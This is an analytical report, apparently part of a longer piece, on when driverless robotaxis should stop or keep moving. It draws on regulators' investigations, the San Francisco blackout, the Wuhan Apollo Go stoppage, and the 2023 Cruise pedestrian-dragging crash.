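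In an earlier case, federal investigators had access to more than one company's narratives. NHTSA opened the case on 12 December 2022 after reports that cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked needlessly hard and became immobile in traffic. The case initially covered an estimated 242 vehicles, three crashes and two injuries. The investigators collected data from Cruise and five other operators.

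In the hard-braking half of the case, NHTSA examined 7,632 events and found that Cruise's vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Investigators selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, so the total includes justified braking. The regulator asked for a recall on 17 July 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive, and Cruise filed one on 9 August. The company wrote that its software could brake unexpectedly when it mispredicted the path of a close follower, when a close follower reduced the precision of its sensors, or when it reacted wrongly to something ahead. Cruise updated the software across its fleet, and NHTSA closed the case on 20 August.

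NHTSA found that the risk from Cruise's immobile cars depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. None of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. This is the best evidence that a stopped robotaxi is usually harmless, but NHTSA did not say how many incidents it had reviewed, and Cruise's cars drove mainly on city streets, where drivers have more time to react to an obstacle.

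### "When unsure, stop"

Tandon and colleagues trace the habit of stopping under uncertainty to an assumption that less motion means less risk. A stationary car cannot hit anyone, which is the everyday reason for stopping when unsure, but it justifies stopping only if several other premises also hold.

Other vehicles often hit stationary cars, so the argument is wrong to assume that a car does harm only by hitting people. In at least 41 of the 78 serious crashes, another vehicle struck a Waymo that was standing still. Most of those Waymos had good reason to stop, often at a red light, so the figure doesn't show that they should have kept moving, but it does show that standing still offers limited protection. The stopped car on US 101 caused harm without any contact.

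A stopped car can also harm people by being in the way. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026 that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance that was responding. Tandon and colleagues report that first responders had to steer it away by hand. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* identifies the car as a Waymo and adds that the company declined to attend a public safety meeting that city officials called afterwards. The harm from such a delay depends on how long it lasts and how urgently the patients need care, and crash counts don't include it. They would also leave out the repeated unplanned stops that San Francisco's transport agency complained of in 2023, which blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.

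Another premise is that other drivers will see the stopped car and get around it. Nearly all of them do, as the Cruise findings suggest. But every passing driver is another chance for a mistake. If each one independently has a probability *p* of crashing, the chance of at least one crash after *n* drivers have passed is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If one driver in 1,000 would crash and 20 vehicles pass each minute, the chance of at least one crash is about 4.5% after 2 minutes and 18 seconds (46 vehicles) and about 59% after 45 minutes (900 vehicles). The 1-in-1,000 probability is invented, and a queue or a police car with flashing lights would lower each driver's risk over time. But the calculation shows why a stop that seems harmless for two minutes may not be safe for much longer. On US 101, the first four drivers appeared to cope well, which did not show that the stop was safe.

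The argument also depends on somebody moving the car soon. A remote operator first has to understand what has happened inside and around the vehicle, often through the vehicle's own sensors, and may have other vehicles to look after. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told US senators that firefighters may be unable to use a phone in bulky gloves, or to hear the remote operator through the car's speakers over the noise of an emergency. Written instructions are of limited use when crews have no time to find the right ones, and NHTSA keeps 636 emergency guides for electric vehicles alone. Smith wants first responders to have manual controls, with safeguards, so they can drive the vehicle away themselves. A bill before the House of Representatives at the time could have prevented states from requiring such controls.

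The vehicle also has to stop safely. The ten Cruise crashes and the Zoox collisions show that stopping is sometimes unsafe, particularly when the vehicle brakes hard with someone close behind.

The most important premise is that driving on would be more dangerous than stopping, and whether that is true depends on the source of the software's uncertainty. If it cannot distinguish a child from a shadow ahead, driving on could kill someone within a second, and a short stop gives the sensors time to collect more evidence. A car that has left its permitted area can still detect the lanes and other vehicles, but it lacks evidence that it drives well enough on this kind of road, so it should leave the road soon, at a sensible speed. Driving for one more minute outside the permitted area may be less risky than staying stopped across an on-ramp for 45 minutes.

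Stopping when unsure is a sound rule if the doubt is about what is directly ahead, the road is slow, the car is easy to see and help is close. On a motorway, stopping can be badly wrong, even if the software's uncertainty is justified.

### Should a stop in a traffic lane count as minimal risk?

Smith has long argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022), he distinguishes an "attainable" condition from an "expected" one. The attainable condition is the best stop the ADS can manage in its present state. The expected condition is the stop a fully working ADS could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If the attainable stop is worse than the expected one, the ADS has failed, even if no better stop was possible in its present state.

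Smith gives three examples of a car that stops in a traffic lane. In the first, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and no driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder. In the second, a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. Stopping in the lane meets the expected standard in both cases. In the third, the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it would need to check for a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but Smith counts this as a failure of the ADS because the wheels, brakes and road would all have allowed the car to pull over.

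He proposes, as a minimum, that a vehicle that cannot finish its trip should stop outside the active travel lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. The US 101 stop would not meet that minimum. There was no shoulder where the car stopped, but an ADS qualified for freeways could presumably have kept driving until it found a place to pull off.

Smith argues that SAE International's standard becomes circular without a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it cannot continue, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop the system can manage counts, a car that can brake to a halt in its lane will always meet the requirement. Every level 3 system that stops when its driver fails to respond would then qualify as level 4, erasing the difference between the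 levels. In his December 2025 post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applied this argument to robotaxis that wait for remote assistance. He wrote that a vehicle is arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

He concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. He answers that J3016 already draws this line in its definition of failure mitigation. That is a fair answer to SAE International, but an investigator would still have to decide which side of the line a broken actuator falls on.

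The deer strike provides the best argument for allowing stops in a traffic lane. A car that has lost its sensors cannot detect traffic in the lane it must cross to reach the shoulder. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged lidar should probably stop where it is. NHTSA's finding on Cruise suggests that such stops rarely injure anyone on city streets. A rule that treats every stop as a failure might encourage companies to make damaged vehicles creep towards the kerb, which could injure more people than the stops do.

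Smith has anticipated part of this. His floor does not require a damaged car to pull over. The ADS should still reduce risk as far as it can, and a failure does not necessarily deserve condemnation. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the stop afterwards. That label matters if a regulator counts failures or a company wants to sell a system as level 4. A company could avoid the label by fitting backup sensors, which would make people safer, but it could also program risky moves. The floor therefore seems more useful for judging a design than for choosing a manoeuvre in the moment. A regulator who adopted it would need to watch for collisions on the way to the shoulder as well as stops in the lane.

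International rules have so far moved in the opposite direction. In his December 2025 post, Smith regretted that "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition". He did not explain why, but the new name implies only some reduction in risk, which makes it harder to argue that a particular stop falls short. It is arguably more accurate, since SAE International's definition never required the lowest possible risk. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, United Nations negotiators replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of a draft regulation on automated driving in May 2026, and the UN's vehicle forum adopted the text in June as Regulation No. 185.

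GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that a vehicle in this condition should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Possible places to stop include a traffic lane, a shoulder, somewhere beyond the next highway exit, and the nearest parking spot. The choice would depend on the situation and on what the system can do. Smith wants to remove the dependence on the system's abilities.

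Other parts of the UN rules might partly serve as a minimum standard. A draft companion global regulation requires an ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A careful driver who took the wrong ramp onto US 101 would have continued to the next exit. An authority could apply that test to a bad stop only if it knew the stop had happened.

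SAE International pointed out in an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that companies must report a failure to reach the condition when one is required, but need not report reaching it in an unsafe place. The text does not define an unsafe place either. A company might therefore never have to report a stop like the one in Miami under that requirement, since the car was in park across an on-ramp and there was no crash. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in September the UK listed the definition of the condition, and a vehicle's duties after reaching it, among the open questions for the next phase of the work.

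## When a whole fleet stops at once

Drivers can usually get round one stopped robotaxi, and the company can send someone to collect it. Both are harder when hundreds of cars stop on the same evening. In common-cause stopping, many vehicles stop because of a shared trigger, such as a power cut or a failed server, and together they block part of a city.

A regulator who looks only at the average time cars spend stuck cannot tell whether they stop independently or all at once from a common cause. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends 0.1% of its time stuck. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once is about 1 in 9 million. If they all get stuck together, the whole fleet is stopped for about nine hours a year, and no car is stuck the rest of the time.

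The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. One stopped car on a street with two lanes leaves a lane open, but two side by side block the street. If ten times as many cars stop at random places in the same streets, the number of such pairs rises about a hundredfold. In his Stanford CIS post, Smith noted that images of San Francisco's jams showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If ten of them stand in a row, the nine at the back can't move until the one at the front does, so remote assistants who treat each car as a separate case may put in a lot of work without clearing much of the jam.

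### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some Waymos put on their hazard lights and stopped at junctions without crossing, while others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

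Waymo published its account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Occasionally a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests came in a "concentrated spike". The backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and said they had worked well in smaller outages.

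More detail came out when the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) answered in a filing on 30 January. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

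| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
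| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to clear a car from a fire crew's route; ten minutes later a dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge, so the backlog probably doesn't explain why it was there. Waymo has not said exactly why requests jumped at about 5 pm. The sun had just set, and a junction without signals or street lamps is presumably harder to judge in the dark, but heavier traffic could also have caused the jump.

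Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number that were there. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

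These figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. A car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it may be counted both as a stop and as one of the 7,000 crossings. A two-minute wait also counts the same as a forty-minute one, although only the longer wait is likely to hold up an ambulance for long.

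### Why the queue ran away

Suppose a team of remote assistants can answer 8 requests a minute, and a blackout raises the number of requests to 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests have come in and the team, working at full capacity, has answered 480 (80%). The other 120 cars are still waiting, and the newest will block a junction for 120 ÷ 8 = 15 minutes while it waits for a check that used to take seconds.

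Nothing much warns of this while requests stay below capacity. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that requests arrive at random and treats the team as one very fast assistant. The average time from request to answer, in minutes, is then

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{requests per minute}}.$$

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer, with capacity for 8 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds |
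| 4 | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 1 minute |
| 7.5 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | No stable average: 15 minutes after an hour, and rising |

An outage that triples requests from 2 a minute to 6 delays each car by an extra 20 seconds. A company could go through several such outages and reasonably conclude that its checks caused little delay. Waymo's experience with smaller outages fits the upper rows of the table but was a poor basis for predicting the bottom one.

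A real queue wouldn't grow quite so steadily. A waiting car makes no new requests, so with these numbers the backlog would grow more slowly and level off once about a fifth of the fleet was waiting. But stationary cars also make a junction more confusing for everyone else, which may prompt more requests and make each one take longer to answer.

The backlog also lasts longer than the surge in requests. If requests fell to 2 a minute after the first hour, the team would still need 20 minutes to clear the 120 cars. Waymo's suspension probably didn't cut requests that sharply, because cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension, although people may also wait before reporting a stuck car.

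More staff would help up to a point. A team with capacity for 12 requests a minute would answer each in 30 seconds on average when 10 arrived a minute, but a blackout that produced 20 a minute would overwhelm it too. Reducing the number of requests may work better. During a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests about signals that are dark for the same reason, and one person can confirm that the power is out across a whole district. If that information halved the requests from 10 to 5 a minute, the original team could answer each in about 20 seconds. Cars would still have reason to send some requests, because they also have to determine whether drivers on the cross street are giving way.

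### What Waymo changed and what officials found

Waymo has done roughly this. It told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask for fewer confirmations, and that a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. In the example above, staff who acted on an alert after 10 minutes would find 20 cars waiting instead of 120. These changes are sensible, but confirmation requests were only part of the problem.

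Waymo also has a telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in remote assistance requests, which it also blamed for the stuck cars.

Meanwhile, the city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. The large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis. A blackout strands people in lifts and sets off building alarms, so it increases the need for clear streets and free dispatchers while stopped robotaxis are blocking streets and occupying dispatchers. If the robotaxis had stopped independently over the year, most stops would have fallen on days when the city had staff to spare.

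SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes. The agency believes many more incidents went unrecorded because staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes it can't cleanly separate the harm done by stopped cars from that done by the outage.

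Officials had to press Waymo for even this much information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a state conference on 9 January that the company's cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo at first said its count of stops was confidential and released it only in the later filing. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives apologised and described extra training for the hotline and a system for ranking problems by urgency. They would not say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

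They did give one staffing figure, 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company could increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand. It evidently did not do so fast enough on 20 December. A ratio of 1 to 43 may be adequate on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same moment, but a common cause makes many cars need help at once.

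Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules. SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans and joint exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The city's argument is stronger. Although Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", dispatchers had already struggled with the same hotline during another emergency in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Power cuts and earthquakes will also happen again, perhaps with many more robotaxis on the streets.

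Another mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, a problem that better information about dark signals would not have solved. Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A state law passed in 2024 already required that, from 1 July 2026, emergency services be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The commission does not appear to have issued a final finding on the December blackout.

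### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at about 9 pm. In a statement reported by Firstpost, they confirmed that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. They said that passengers had got out safely, that nobody was hurt, and that the cause was a "system failure" still under investigation. A traffic police officer gave the widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars.

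Press reports include details missing from the police statement. EVMagz reported that some cars stopped on elevated highways. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that cars had halted in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway, some for more than 30 minutes, and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. The app still showed trips as normal, and riders could not reach customer service. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of cars hit from behind. These collisions are compatible with the police finding of no injuries, but they suggest that the lack of injuries was partly luck.

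Baidu did not explain the cause in detail. Its customer service staff told local media that the trouble was linked to "network abnormalities". City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a representative claimed to know of no widespread malfunction. The Chinese outlet The Paper, citing unnamed industry insiders, reported that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy that made them stop. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency also thought a broken communication link was the most likely cause.

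The explanation is plausible because few things other than a shared network or server could stop 100 cars on different roads in one evening. But a faulty software update or a bad map could also do it, and the police phrase "system failure" fits all of these.

If the insiders were right, Wuhan is a purer case of common-cause stopping than San Francisco. Waymo's cars got into trouble over about an hour as a queue built up, and staff who noticed early could have intervened. In Wuhan, staff would have had no queue to watch, because the same rule would have stopped every car as soon as the link failed. The surroundings were also worse in Wuhan, because drivers on the expressway had no reason to expect stationary cars in the main lanes, whereas traffic in San Francisco was already crawling.

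A car that loses its connection to the company still has working cameras and brakes, so an Apollo Go car on an elevated road could presumably have driven to the next exit and parked. Ending the trip is defensible, because the company can't intervene if something else goes wrong, and the lost connection might be a symptom of an attack or corrupted data. But neither reason justifies stopping at once in a fast lane, especially when the whole fleet is affected and the company can't count on sending someone quickly to each car.

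### How China responded

Two weeks later, the industry ministry and officials from the public security and transport ministries told local governments to inspect their own road-test programmes, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). The authorities also suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the pause halted expansion and new test projects and also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Including competitors makes some sense after a common-cause failure, since their fleets may depend on remote links in much the same way.

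Local governments kept writing rules for tests and paid services. The guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists new measures in the Pingshan district of Shenzhen in May, in Jiangmen and Xinjiang in September, and in Shanghai in October. These measures set the conditions for permits, so they don't show when, or how fully, the authorities lifted the pause on new licences.

Shanghai requires companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. They must also have one remote safety officer for each car, or one for every three with approval. If every car in a fleet asked for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait 2 minutes with one officer for three cars, and 42 minutes with one for 43. Shanghai's staffing rule would largely prevent a queue like San Francisco's, but it gives up much of the labour that driverless taxis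 are meant to save. It would not help if the remote link had failed. The 15-minute rule would still apply, but a company that can meet it for one car with a single crew would need dozens of crews for 100.

China has also adopted its first mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026. The industry ministry announced it in early August, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard is dated 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The ministry was already working on it before the Wuhan stoppage.

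TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. The clearest accounts of the requirement are press summaries of the draft that the ministry released for comment in June. According to Global China EV, a level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task, and oversight shifts to the system's own ability to handle risk. This rule may not address what happened in Wuhan, although it sounds like a direct response. A car that loses its link and brakes to a halt in its lane has not relied on remote assistance. A car that requests confirmation at a dark signal also does its own driving, since the assistant only tells it whether to go, so on a literal reading both fleets might have complied.

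The standard also requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies. This requirement may matter more, because a taxi driver whose phone lost its signal on an elevated road would keep driving, and wouldn't wait 15 minutes at a dark traffic light. It is not yet clear whether inspectors will apply the comparison to a lost link. Cars already in service may have longer to comply. The June draft gave models with existing approval until 1 August 2028, according to a summary by Internet Info Agency (2026).

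## Moving or staying put after a crash

Most of the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan had not hit anyone. The choice between stopping and moving is harder after a collision, because someone may be under the car or against it. Staying in the lane still risks a second collision, but pulling over may drag or crush a person the sensors have missed.

Neither choice is right in every crash:

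| After the crash | If the car pulls over at once | If the car stays |
|---|---|---|
| It has scraped another car on a motorway | It gets out of the way of fast traffic | Someone may hit it at high speed |
| A pedestrian is lying just ahead of it | It may run over them | It may shield them from traffic behind |
| A pedestrian is underneath it | It drags them | Rescuers can lift the car |
| A wheel is on someone's foot | It may free the foot or injure the person further | The weight stays on the foot |

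A human driver who isn't sure what has happened can get out and look, but a robotaxi has to rely on its sensors or on a person elsewhere.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street, and a woman began to cross on the far side. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed this analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table follows his timeline and counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

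| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15 mph | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
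| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | Its front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Braking | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph afterwards | It sets off to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good about 20 feet further on, with a rear tyre on her legs |

The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools, and she survived with severe injuries.

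### The evidence the software did not use

The software made its first error before anyone was hurt. It was tracking the woman and the Nissan accurately, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked each path only for conflict with the robotaxi's route, not with the other path, so the robotaxi kept accelerating.

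The robotaxi's camera captured the Nissan hitting her. Within a second, the software began to lose track of her as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. It had tracked her for about 36 seconds, and a person just struck a few feet away must still be close by, but once the track broke up, the robotaxi behaved as if she had gone. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent what a collision in the next lane would do to the people involved. Uber's test car had also lost useful tracking history before its fatal crash in 2018.

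When she landed in front of the robotaxi, the software detected only "occupied space". As a precaution, Cruise had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible person, so the car braked hard. But the braking command came about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

The software then had to classify the crash. After a frontal collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was, but after a side collision it was supposed to make an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving out of traffic. The collision detection system used the latest object tracks to locate the impact. Because the woman was so close to the car and so low, its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the system placed her at the side of the car.

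Two other pieces of evidence indicated a frontal impact. The car had braked a quarter of a second earlier because something was directly ahead, and 0.23 seconds after contact, its left front wheel went over her and triggered the anti-lock brakes. Neither changed the classification, because the system was relying on the track.

The software's mistake was about where the woman was. Exponent found that recognising her as a human being would not have changed its response, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian.

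It also got its own position wrong. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, with a cycle lane behind flexible posts to its right, so it already met the requirement for an outermost lane stop. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software determined that it still had to find an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was, even though it had misjudged the crash. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors and the software has to cope with them.

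The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It had requested help from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman suggests that its training data had not included legs sticking out from under the car. At 3.8 seconds, a wheel began to slip because her body was resisting the car's movement. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software classified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a sensor failure. This was also wrong, but it made the car stop. The manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

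### What a careful driver would have done

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known they had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". Koopman agrees, but the two disagree about whether a careful driver would have hit the woman at all.

Exponent thought a reasonable driver probably could not have avoided the robotaxi's impact. A driver typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's.

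Adding up those times overstates the difficulty, because a car covers less ground once it starts to brake. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped short of the woman if it had commanded the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact. A driver with similar brakes would therefore have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking after the Nissan hit her. A driver taken by surprise would have had to react at the fast end of Exponent's range to do that. A driver who was already worried about a woman stranded in the road might have reacted in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, Exponent's range for expected hazards, and stopped in time. Even that driver would have needed a clear view, and Exponent points out that glare or a windscreen pillar might have blocked it.

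Exponent also wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with the same figures, because 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer that had both parties in view.

Koopman starts with how the robotaxi drove before the crash. It more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, apparently regardless of the signals. A careful driver would have slowed down, leaving more time to react to surprises.

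A rough calculation supports Koopman. If the robotaxi had held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.4 seconds later than it did. That would have left about 2.2 seconds between her landing and the impact, instead of 0.78. Even with the same half-second delay before braking, the robotaxi should have stopped before reaching her, provided the Nissan's collision with her happened the same way.

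Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that people being hit and thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. A crash two years later, in September 2025, supports his view. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo as it turned into a car park, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. The motorcyclist died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

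Koopman is more cautious about the half-second delay. Some delay is probably unavoidable, because a quicker trigger would cause more phantom braking. Slowing near a stranded pedestrian avoids much of that trade-off. It delays the car by a few seconds and doesn't require the software to identify a tumbling body within half a second.

### The recall

Cruise met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video. Its staff did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Koopman argues that this lack of openness did Cruise more damage than the crash.

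On 2 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The company wrote that, with the updated software, the car would have stayed still after the 2 October crash.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet driving that much would have one such collision every three weeks to seven months.

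Cruise did not explain how the new software would recognise these crashes. The software may have become better at telling a frontal collision from a side one, in which case the car could still drag a person if the software misjudged where they were. Or it may have kept the car still whenever it might have hit a person, which would be safer for anyone underneath but would block more lanes. Which of these the update did matters more than whether it would have handled one crash correctly, as Cruise said it would.

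The update got little testing on public roads. Cruise installed it in its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before restarting that service, but the company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Only five involved a collision, so even the full record offered little evidence of how the cars behaved after hitting someone.

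### A foot under a tyre

Staying put went wrong in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. Just after midnight, two passengers in the back of a moving Waymo took off their seatbelts and opened a door. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the car detected the open door and began to slow in its lane. One passenger, a teenager, stepped out before it stopped, and the right rear tyre came to rest on his foot.

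It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted that side of the car. A passer-by had called them after hearing the teenager screaming for help. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) adds that a police officer overheard the teenager saying that the Waymo had told him to get out in the middle of the street. The company said that he had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph. He went to hospital with what the company called moderate injuries, but the foot was not broken.

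A rule that a car must remain stationary after hitting a person would have produced this result. Staying put was reasonable for the first few seconds, because the teenager might have fallen beside the wheel or the other passenger might have been climbing out after him. But within a minute, anyone who could see and hear the scene would have known that the car's weight was the problem.

Understanding AI judged that the car "definitely should not have stayed in place" for so long. Eight minutes does seem too long, but that doesn't mean the software should have driven off the foot by itself. Rolling back a short way might have freed him, or might have crushed his leg if he had fallen behind the wheel. The emergency crew lifted the car instead of rolling it. It is unclear from Waymo's account whether they thought that was safer or had no way to make the car move.

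The two cases suggest that a car should stay put by default on slow streets, because someone can usually correct a mistaken decision to stay but not a mistaken decision to move. The Cruise robotaxi did its additional harm in about seven seconds, before anyone could intervene. In Scottsdale the harm lasted for minutes, and somebody could have ended it in that time.

Sometimes there isn't time to wait for a crew. Someone with a wheel on their chest may not survive an eight-minute wait, the car may be on fire, or, on a motorway, the next vehicle may arrive within seconds.

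### What a better rule needs

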